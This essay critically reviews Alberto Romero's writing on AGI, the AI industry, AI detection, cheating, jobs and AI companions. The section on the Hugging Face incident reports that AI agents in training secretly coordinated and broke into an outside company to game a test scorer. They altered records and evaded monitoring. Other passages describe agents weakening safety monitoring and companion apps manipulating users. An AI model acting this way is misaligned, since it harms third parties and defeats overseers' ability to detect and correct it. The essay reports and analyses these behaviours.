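The comparison leaves out the sailor who moves to a faster ship. AGI research needs enormous computing power, so a researcher who expects AGI soon has good reason to go where there is more of it, or where they will have more influence over what the company builds. Money also matters more than Romero allowed. Someone who owns shares in OpenAI and then joins Meta has a stake in both, which is sensible for anyone who expects one company to win but doesn't know which. The motive for moving matters, although Romero said it didn't, because several of the possible motives are consistent with a sincere belief in AGI.

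His last step is weaker still. Even if every researcher who moved had privately given up on AGI, they could have been wrong. The shortest forecast he cited came from the AI Futures Project, the team behind the scenario "AI 2027". The project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, reported that all its authors expected AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. This is only a forecast, but it was based mainly on an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory, which is much better evidence than who had changed jobs.

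In the same essay, Romero cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI expected revenue of over $12 billion in 2025 and more than $125 billion in 2029, the first year it expected positive cash flow. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion and Anthropic, which was also losing money, at about $60 billion. Romero repeated a question from David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia about when the industry would earn the $600 billion a year it needed to justify its spending. He also took up Tim O'Reilly's complaint that AI companies sell below cost and compete for investors instead of customers. Romero had no money in the industry himself, but he feared that companies that failed to reach AGI would settle for getting rich from products designed to hold people's attention.

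Investors have been more patient than he suggested. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in November 2026, and the market valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. That is 29 times the value Romero gave. But a share price measures what investors expect, and Cahn had asked about revenue. OpenAI's revenue growth was reportedly stagnating, according to a Fortune article from December.

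### The supposed plot against AGI

Eight weeks after accusing researchers of not believing in AGI, Romero (2025) accused the heads of the big technology companies of trying to get rid of the idea in *Inside the AI Industry's Plot to Kill AGI*. He argued that they had used AGI to win over enthusiasts and justify huge spending, but wanted to drop it now that it was proving hard and Washington cared more about competing with China. He gave himself a 75–80% chance of being right, while admitting that he had only "breadcrumbs" and might sound like a conspiracy theorist. He made an exception for Hassabis, whom he considered a real scientist.

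His evidence was a collection of statements:

- Altman had said that AGI was not a good concept, and had written a newspaper article about AI and democracy without mentioning it.
- Eric Schmidt, formerly the head of Google, had warned that Silicon Valley's fixation on AGI was alienating the public and helping China.
- OpenAI and Microsoft had privately defined AGI as a system that could make $100 billion in profits.
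- Jensen Huang of Nvidia had joked away the difference between people and machines by saying that he was already "surrounded by superintelligence".
- Elon Musk expected superintelligence the following year, while Satya Nadella of Microsoft dismissed claims of AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

It is hard to see a plan in this. Musk was raising expectations while Nadella was lowering them, and Nadella had his own reason, the AGI clause in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI. Romero answered that all of them wanted money. They probably did, but companies with the same motive and opposite interests can contradict each other without coordinating. Any statement would also fit his thesis, whether an executive calls AGI distant, imminent or already here. He had good evidence that executives redefine AGI whenever it suits them, but 75–80% was far too high a probability for a deliberate effort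 to kill the idea.

Five months later, in *How the Businessmen Lost the AI Race*, Romero (2026) described the industry differently. He noted that Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where they appeared on a panel called The Day After AGI, and that Altman was not there. He saw in the panel a "fundamental shift", with scientists now in the lead, though attendance at Davos is weak evidence of who is winning a technological race. The essay doesn't flatly contradict the earlier one, since Hassabis was already his exception and he had not listed Amodei among those he blamed. But the panel's title shows that AGI was still a prominent idea.

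In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hailed GPT-6 Astra as a new era of AGI. OpenAI was one of the companies Romero had most suspected of taking part in the plot he described, and it was willing to use the word "AGI" again once it had a product that seemed to deserve it.

### Altman, Google and China

Romero's distrust of Altman also affected how he read him. He liked Altman's optimistic June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, but warned that with Altman "we can never let our guard down". In *‘The Gentle Singularity’ If Sam Altman Were Candid*, Romero (2025) therefore asked OpenAI's own model o3 to interpret the essay in the manner of Leo Strauss, the philosopher who looked for hidden meanings in political texts. He told o3 to go through it paragraph by paragraph and then rewrite it as if Altman could speak freely. The exercise works as a joke about a son judging his father,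 but it is worthless as evidence about Altman because the instructions assumed a hidden message and o3 had to produce one. Altman's change of position on regulation is a much better reason for distrust.

Romero's view of Google also changed with events. In January he counted Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, among the scientists taking the lead. On 28 July he published *The Actual Reason Why Google "Fell Out" of the AI Race Changes Everything*, which received 432 likes, about three times as many as any of his other essays that summer. He had also claimed that something "changes everything" in his GPT-5 essay of January 2025, but it turned out to change rather little.

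That July he also wrote three essays about China within a week. One was about Moonshot, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and another was called *7 Consequences of America Finally Losing Its AI Edge to China*. That headline went too far. In November an American official told Reuters that Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but did not say they had closed it. But the case for open models became stronger that same month, when someone broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. Its engineers tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, but safeguards blocked much of the work, so the engineers finished it with GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model running on their own machines.

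### The Hugging Face incident

Romero's essay *The AI Industry Has a Really Dark Secret You Should Know About*, published on 2 September 2026, describes in about 11,000 words how OpenAI's own agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face. In May, agents in training at OpenAI had found a way to leave messages for one another, which nobody had intended. OpenAI removed their message board unknowingly on 4 July, while repairing something else, and then resumed its experiments. Within days the agents had a new board. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI realised it was responsible only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the break-in public.

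Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, found that the agents broke into Hugging Face to learn more about the automatic scorer for a cybersecurity test they were taking. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* explains that the agents feared the scorer would detect from their records that they had cheated. The scorer did not check the records. Most people had assumed that the agents wanted the test answers, but the agents could already produce the answer to any question.

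Romero blamed the way developers train agents. The same rewards that had made models so good at mathematics also teach them to pass a check by any means. He imagined a hospital agent that has to reconcile two records of a patient's medicine, one listing a weekly dose and the other a daily dose. The agent can't find out which is right, so it changes "weekly" to "daily" to make the records match. This completes the task, but the patient gets a deadly dose. The example illustrates misalignment, the gap between what people want from an AI and what it pursues, and shows why an AI doesn't need hatred or ambition to be dangerous.

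On this point he now agreed with the AI-risk advocates. He mocked sceptics who say that models only predict the next word, arguing that a tsunami destroys your house whether or not Poseidon sent it. He wrote that no human life is beyond the task for a sufficiently persistent agent: "Not one life. Not all." In 2023 he had doubted that the worst would happen, but now he wrote that he would see no reason to panic only if the trouble were confined to OpenAI, and that it had already spread to other companies, including Anthropic. He accepted Redwood's view that these agents pursued high scores short-sightedly and had no long-term plans of their own. Even so, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, thought the incident felt like "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

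The dark secret of his title is that AI companies "are no longer in control". He expected similar incidents to keep happening whatever the companies did, because defenders can only prepare for attacks they can imagine. The builders of a medieval castle would not have thought of air raids. But a company does not have to imagine every attack if it can watch what its agents are doing, and OpenAI believed that monitoring their reasoning would have prevented this one. Romero was right to ask in reply how long that would remain true. In December the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

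His prediction has held up so far. In October, according to ABC News, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. His stronger claim, that "nothing is enough" as long as companies keep building better agents, is a guess about systems nobody has seen. He treated the unknowns about AI as proof here, although in 2023 he had wanted people to acknowledge them as unknowns.

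Romero called OpenAI's negligence "considerable", citing the company's decision to reduce the model's safeguards for the experiment, its failure to turn on monitoring, and missing files that made some agents' tasks impossible to complete. He still argued that the incident was "much less a human issue than an AI issue", which is hard to reconcile with his list, since OpenAI could have avoided every item on it. He did not believe that the company had staged the incident to frighten politicians, but he thought its marketing department was making good use of it.

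In a footnote he criticised METR for investigating what the agents did and why, rather than how OpenAI had failed. METR depends on companies for access, and it admitted that this had affected some of its decisions about what to publish. The inquiry's limits support his complaint, since it took six days and did not cover 13 to 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. But he went too far in saying that everything in the report was more or less aligned with OpenAI's goals. OpenAI had called the agents' exchanges "recognizably collaborative", and by his own account METR showed that this was a spectacular understatement. He also complained that other writers had left out the humans, but he spent most of his own essay on the agents' "hive society", their sacrifices and their "jagged morality". In another footnote he admitted that he wasn't sure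 such words applied to them.

He also got one of METR's findings wrong, writing that some agents had tried to bring in a human and that others had stopped them. His example is an agent that wanted to email a dataset's owner to ask for access, not to report the attack. The investigators found three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting people to misconduct, and none in which it did so. He was right that the agents mostly failed to hide what they had done, but one of their tricks altered parts of about 7% of the records the investigators examined, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. The investigators also relied on AI models to read most of the material, and could not rule out that the models had misled them.

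Romero had little faith in the proposed remedies. In July nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies, including Amodei, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. He answered "Nice try" and pointed out that Washington was telling other countries to choose between America and China. In August more than 100 companies signed a letter about defence against cyberattacks, and he noted that no big Chinese developer had signed. He had taken the same view of the pause letter in 2023, and he still had no better proposal. But his old claim that companies would go on until they fell over had come partly true. After the attack OpenAI delayed Astra and suspended its largest planned training run, although the damage was far less than at Hiroshima. It released Astra within days of his essay.

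## Claims about writing, art, study and work, based on experience and observation

Romero's essays on culture draw on what he has noticed as a writer, a reader and a user of AI tools, and sometimes on a single news story. They rarely rely on studies. He knows writing much better than he knows what happens inside OpenAI, so his experience is better evidence here. It is still one person's experience, and he has changed his mind on several of these subjects.

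### Why AI writes badly

In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, Romero published *I Co-Wrote This With an AI Writing Tool* (Romero, 2022) and challenged readers to work out which parts the tool had written. He thought such tools could not master language because they could not understand a person's intent or have any of their own, but he expected them to help writers more than replace them. A year later, in *In Defense of AI Writing From a Writer Who Doesn't AI-Write*, Romero (2023) defended users of these tools against "elitism". He was responding to an essay by Vauhini Vara, and he considered an article she had written with GPT-3 her best work.

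Romero had a practical reason for not using AI writing tools himself. In *You Are Killing Your Greatest Ideas*, Romero (2023) observed that once a tool sends a writer in one direction, following it is more comfortable than coming up with a different idea. He pasted the paragraph making this point into ChatGPT, which continued in the same direction. A later version of the essay in The Algorithmic Bridge contrasts ChatGPT, which could not go back over its words, with a writer who rereads and rewrites. Romero then doubted that the difference was very significant, because people also tend to stick with the idea they started from.

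Reasoning models have since weakened this contrast, because they can try out a plan and drop it before they answer. But in April 2025 Romero still saw no improvement in AI prose. *Why AI Isn't Getting Better at Writing* (Romero, 2025) calls the trend "a plateau". He admitted that he used to expect AI to overtake people at everything, as it had at chess, and he was amused that writing, which many people rank below science, had turned out to be harder for AI.

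Romero's explanation in his 2026 essay on mathematics, that nobody can fully put a writer's skill into words, is only half convincing. A model can learn a skill from examples even if nobody has written down its rules, as language models did with translation. His stronger point is that developers have no reliable way to reward good prose. If the people who judge a model's essays can't agree on what is good, or like the wrong things, more training will not help much.

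Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* attributes the problem to what impresses undemanding readers. AI picks up every easy technique that works, such as "It's not X — it's Y!", and uses it until careful readers are sick of it. On this account, a company could reduce the problem by finding better judges.

The weakness seems to go beyond phrasing. 404 Media reported on StoryScope, a method for recognising AI fiction from features of the narrative, such as the number of subplots. The researchers took 10,272 stories by people, had one of Google's models turn each into a prompt, and gave the prompts to five recent models. This is better evidence than Romero's own judgement, but it concerns detection by software and doesn't show whether readers notice such patterns or mind them. In 2020, human judges were barely better than chance at identifying news articles written by GPT-3.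 Romero believes that anyone can learn to recognise AI prose with enough practice, and that he does it better than the best detector, "although I have no evidence to support this claim".

Romero's idea of taste fits the complaint about overused techniques. In his July 2026 essay *Intelligence Can Be Rented But Taste Must Be Earned*, he compared AI to the steam engine, which made physical strength much less valuable without abolishing it. Because anyone can now rent intelligence for $20 a month and hand a task to an agent, Romero thought three other things would decide who succeeds: imagination, the willingness to act, and taste. He called taste "the art of restraint", by which he meant knowing what not to create. Subscribers can generate endless things to publish, but they still need the judgment and character to throw most of them away.

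Romero based this on six years of watching the industry and advertised it to subscribers as "the exact formula" for success, which is a strong claim to base on observation alone. It is also hard to reconcile with his view that AI fails outside mathematics only because it lacks the right data, since a company with that data could one day rent out taste as well.

### Pangram and the false accusations

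Substack, which hosts Romero's newsletter, forced him to take a more practical position. In July 2026, 404 Media reported that Substack had added Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote, and that any user could scan a piece of writing with it. Some writers called this a witch hunt. A month later, Romero replied in *On Substack-Pangram Partnership* that witch hunts would have been good if witches had really been killing people.

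Romero sees AI "slop", careless text published in bulk, as a tragedy of the commons. Each person who posts it gains a little, but together they ruin the platform because readers stop trusting anything on it. To prevent that, he would accept what he called "a tragedy of the unlucky", in which the AI detector Pangram wrongly flags some honest writers. He said he could be one of them, and that detectors had wrongly flagged him before.

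The number of people falsely accused would depend on the false positive rate, the share of human texts that a detector attributes to AI. Pangram puts the rate for its version 4.0 at 0.0041%, or one text in about 24,000, which would mean roughly 42 false accusations per million human posts. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), an audit from the University of Chicago, compared Pangram with two commercial rivals and one free program. Pangram's false positive and false negative rates were both near zero, even on passages under 50 words and on text that a "humanizer" program had disguised. The rivals were less consistent on those texts.

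A university lecturer ran a smaller test with real coursework. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It*, Pangram correctly rated all 278 student responses from before ChatGPT as human. That is reassuring, but the test is too small to confirm an error rate as low as the company's, since a detector that wrongly flagged one text in 100 would still have about a 6% chance of a perfect result. Straight Arrow News' *Substack’s new AI-detection tool has some critics worried about false flags* gives a reason to be wary of companies' own figures, reporting that outside studies of similar programs found more errors than the makers had advertised.

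The other kind of error weakens Romero's case more. *Is Substack's New AI-Detection Tool Good or Bad for Writers?* (Rob, 2026) quotes an objection from Tony Stubblebine, who runs the rival platform Medium, that a detector's mistakes hurt only honest people because dishonest ones disguise their text first. Stubblebine has a commercial interest in saying so, and he overstates his case when he says that detectors don't work. But Romero had given evidence for his objection three months earlier.

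In May, Romero wrote in *How This Small Startup Achieved a Near-Perfect Record Against AI Slop* that he routinely fooled the AI detector Pangram. He would let AI write as much as 90% of a text and rewrite a few sentences in his own style, and Pangram would classify the result as fully human. Claude had written about half of one section of that article. He explained that laboratory tests miss this because researchers generate text with a model, run it through the detector and count what it misses. He compared this to claiming you have caught every fish in a lake because you caught the ones you put there. He suspected that most people who write with AI blend its words with their own, as he did.

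This was an informal experiment by one skilled writer, but it undermines what he said in August. If any competent writer can get past Pangram, it will deter mainly lazy or clumsy writers. Pangram says that version 4.0 detects 98.83% of the output of commercial humanizers, which Romero cited as progress, but that figure doesn't measure how well it detects text that a person has carefully rewritten.

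His attitude to shame also changed. In May he rejected a witch hunt and wanted to leave public shaming behind, but in August he wrote that "we must be unremorsefully inquisitorial". Both times he quoted the jurist William Blackstone's principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Romero thought Substack respected this principle because it bans nobody and lets writers turn the scanner off. But he also counted on fear of public shame to stop people posting slop. If a label is shameful enough to do that, honest writers who get it by mistake are punished too.

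Romero is more persuasive when he leaves punishment out. A reader with little time may reasonably prefer an essay that someone wrote in full to one that took an unknown amount of care. He also warned readers against judging a process of research, drafting and editing by a single score. He had already filled *How the AI Writing Panic Is Making Us All Worse Writers* with dashes and other supposed signs of AI to mock writers who distort their style to avoid suspicion.

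Some readers of the August essay were not persuaded. One defended disabled people who need help with writing, and asked why anyone should care where a good text came from. Romero had made a similar argument against elitism in 2023. Another wrote, "Let’s get rid of photographers while we're at it", and called them failed painters. Romero had once used the same comparison to defend AI art.

### Image generators and consent

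In 2022 the game designer Jason Allen won a prize at the Colorado State Fair with a picture made in Midjourney, an image generator. Critics complained that AI art took no skill. Romero had agreed, because when he tried Midjourney, a simple prompt produced a decent painting and he felt more like the AI's assistant than its user. But he then saw pictures made with another generator, Stable Diffusion, that he would not have known how to begin.

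In *While AI Artists Thrive, Detractors Worry—But Both Miss What's Coming*, published in The Algorithmic Bridge, Romero compared AI image generators to early cameras. Photography began as a technical skill and became an art over decades, as people discovered what they could do with light, angle and focal length. He predicted that AI art would also become its own category, one so demanding that only a devoted few would succeed at it. He expected the period in which anybody could make impressive pictures to be short.

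The comparison answers the complaint about skill fairly well. But a camera works without other people's paintings, whereas developers train image generators on artists' pictures, usually without asking. In those same months, Romero agreed with AI ethicists that companies should not take people's work without consent or pay, and *How Today's AI Art Debate Will Shape the Creative Landscape* (Romero, 2022) stressed the lack of regulation. His defence of AI art, however, did not address this use of artists' work.

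By December, artists were protesting on the portfolio site ArtStation. In *What You May Have Missed #12*, Romero (2022) wrote that their conflict with advocates of AI art was "growing beyond repair". He admitted that he made his cover images with Midjourney because he could not afford an artist, but for that issue he used a screenshot of the protest because he thought an AI picture "would’ve been in bad taste".

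Three years later he was more interested in what companies wanted the generators for than in who counts as an artist. In July 2025, Romero listed Google's decision to put its video generator on YouTube Shorts among the industry's "perpetual content loops". That autumn OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI videos. The company first said it would allow copyrighted characters unless their owners objected, but it added restrictions after two days of complaints, according to Scientific American's *Marilyn Monroe in Game of Thrones?*. By then users were already joining clips of *South Park* into whole episodes.

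Sora fits Romero's later view better than his earlier one. He had expected the tools to become harder to master, but OpenAI made one that anybody could use to fill a feed. An opt-out rule also reverses consent, because owners have to find out that their work is being used and then object. By 2026 Romero was writing about the problem with some resignation, and his essay on taste describes talent as something AI models can now scrape from the open web.

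### Cheating at Brown

In July 2026, a month before he defended Substack's use of Pangram, Romero described another tragedy of the commons in an essay on university exams, based on a news story. In December 2025 a gunman killed two students at Brown University. One of them, Ella Cook, had just asked the economist Roberto Serrano to be her academic adviser. Serrano told Fortune (2026) that he was concerned for his students' mental health, so he set a take-home midterm exam in his mathematical economics course for the first time in his 34 years at Brown.

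The average score on Serrano's exam was 96, compared with the 60s to the 80s in earlier years, and nearly half the students got 100. Svrluga (2026), in *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating*, reports that Serrano and his assistants gave the exam to ChatGPT, which solved one problem by an odd, convoluted route. The students' answers looked very similar, so Serrano held the final exam in person, and the average fell to 48.

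The professor in the title of Romero's *How a Blind Professor Saw Through His Students’ Cheating* is Serrano, who began losing his sight as a teenager. Romero argues that when AI leads most of a class to cheat, the problem becomes different in kind from earlier cheating. He is answering the objection that cheating is as old as studying, so AI changes only how much of it there is. Universities used to rely on cheating taking time, effort and some courage, and on the risk of getting caught. Pasting a problem into ChatGPT takes seconds and almost no nerve. A professor can warn one cheat, but when most of a class cheats, the professor can no longer trust any take-home exam, and honest students' grades lose their value too.

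That is a good argument, although "kind" may be the wrong word. His argument only needs cheating to have passed the point where the old response works, and it has. He was less convincing when he called most of the students "idiots". In a tragedy of the commons, each person does what benefits them individually, so it happens among intelligent people too. A reader who had taught technical courses made a similar point. They doubted that so many students had suddenly become dishonest and asked how the system had failed them.

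The scores also have more than one possible explanation. Romero reports that 27 students dropped the course or missed the final, including 22 of the 40 who had scored 100 on the midterm, which strongly suggests cheating. The students who stayed averaged 48, well below earlier classes, as one would expect if they had used AI instead of learning the material. But most of the students had enrolled after hearing that they could take the course from home, which may have attracted weaker or less committed students.

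In *Writing Is Not Thinking*, Fourie (2026) uses a formal model to ask whether drafting with AI weakens a person's later ability to reason. The example is an economic historian with an archive and two rival explanations, who consults a language model before stating the problem in her own words. A formal model can show how such harm might arise, but only experiments could show how common it is. Fourie disclosed using AI for more than copy-editing and checked the cited claims against their sources.

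Romero wants universities to embrace AI fully where it teaches and ban it entirely where it lets students avoid learning. Fourie's historian shows why that is hard to apply, since the same question to a model could teach her something or spare her the thinking. For exams, Romero wants students to defend their knowledge aloud, one by one, as in a medieval disputation. He also suggested lifetime expulsion for a first offence, and dismissed workshops on AI literacy as far too soft. Another reader suggested grading students on how well they can justify their work, whether or not they used AI. That would test much the same thing as an oral exam, and nobody would need to catch students using AI.

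### Jobs

Romero expects young workers to lose their practice too. *How AI Will Reshape the World of Work* (Romero, 2026) describes an unspoken bargain in which juniors accept low pay and dull tasks in exchange for working close to experts. Junior journalists learn the rules of the profession by checking facts, transcribing tapes and summarising meetings. AI can now do much of this work, so employers have less reason to hire beginners, who then have no way to become experts. If taste must be earned, beginners would also lose one of the main places to earn it.

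This argument is based on observation and is more specific than his general forecast. According to a list of his views in The Algorithmic Bridge, AI will replace people at some tasks, help them with others, and leave them the tasks that need practical know-how, all at the same time. That is probably true, but almost any employment figures would be consistent with it.

Brookings cites a 2024 study in which 75% of film companies that had adopted AI had reduced, consolidated or eliminated jobs. The study also predicted that AI would disrupt more than 100,000 American entertainment jobs by 2026. Unions commissioned the study, and not all disrupted jobs are lost. More recently, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity far more than software releases. This suggests that companies still need people to decide what to finish and ship, and those decisions usually fall to experienced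 staff. Neither study can confirm the loss that worries Romero most, because neither separates beginners from everyone else.

### From LaMDA to AI companions

Romero has paid more attention to how people react to chatbots than to whether chatbots have feelings. In June 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, meaning that it could feel. Scientific American's *Google Engineer Claims AI Chatbot Is Sentient* recounts that Lemoine had published a conversation with LaMDA that included the line "I am, in fact, a person". Romero responded with The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why 'Is LaMDA Sentient?' Is an Empty Question*. He was struck that people from all backgrounds were starting to read intentions into a model's words, and then to suspect "a spark of sentience".

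Romero was ambivalent about where this would lead. On 5 August, *Algorithms Know You. Soon, They Could Hack You* (Romero, 2022) warned that companies could use much more intimate information to make their algorithms much more addictive. Eighteen days later, the subtitle of *A World of Homo Sapiens and Machina Sapiens* (Romero, 2022) said that a peaceful future required AI "that can socialize with us".

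Such an AI arrived within months. In February 2023 Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, told a user that it was in love with him, as Pringle (2023) reported. Romero covered the episode in *What You May Have Missed #18* as part of the race between Microsoft and Google, under an AI-made picture captioned "Sidney is dead". He was already more concerned with the companies than with the question Lemoine had raised about what was going on inside a machine.

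By July 2025 Romero had a full argument about AI companies' motives. He observed that, like social media companies before them, they measure success by how many people use a product and for how long. He thought chasing those numbers creates addicts, though he doubted anyone had set out to do so. Chatbots flatter their users, which annoys people who want to get work done but pleases the many who want company. People like having their beliefs confirmed and tend to trust what a computer tells them. If they are also lonely, he argued, a chatbot that agrees with everything can make them dependent, which keeps them as customers. "People don’t like it, but they want it," he wrote.

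Romero's argument does not depend on chatbots feeling anything. He claims only that companies have designed them to be agreeable and that lonely users become attached to them. He based this on his observations of the products, and later research supports much of it. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. Many replied with emotional manipulation, such as the line in the title of Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). Users then stayed longer, in some cases producing up to 14 times as much activity after their goodbye.

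*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites an estimate that 52% of American teenagers use AI companions at least a few times a month. But De Freitas studied apps that sell companionship, such as Replika and Chai, while Romero was accusing the whole industry. The line between companion apps and general chatbots is blurred, since people also turn to ChatGPT and Claude for emotional support, as Muldoon and Parke note in *Cruel companionship* (2025). The companies' incentives still differ. Someone who pays a flat $20 a month for ChatGPT, as Romero happily did, costs OpenAI more with every hour of conversation. OpenAI needs that customer to renew, so it has a reason to make ChatGPT pleasant but not to prolong every chat. Advertising, the only credible route to profit Romero could see, would change this because longer use would bring in more income.
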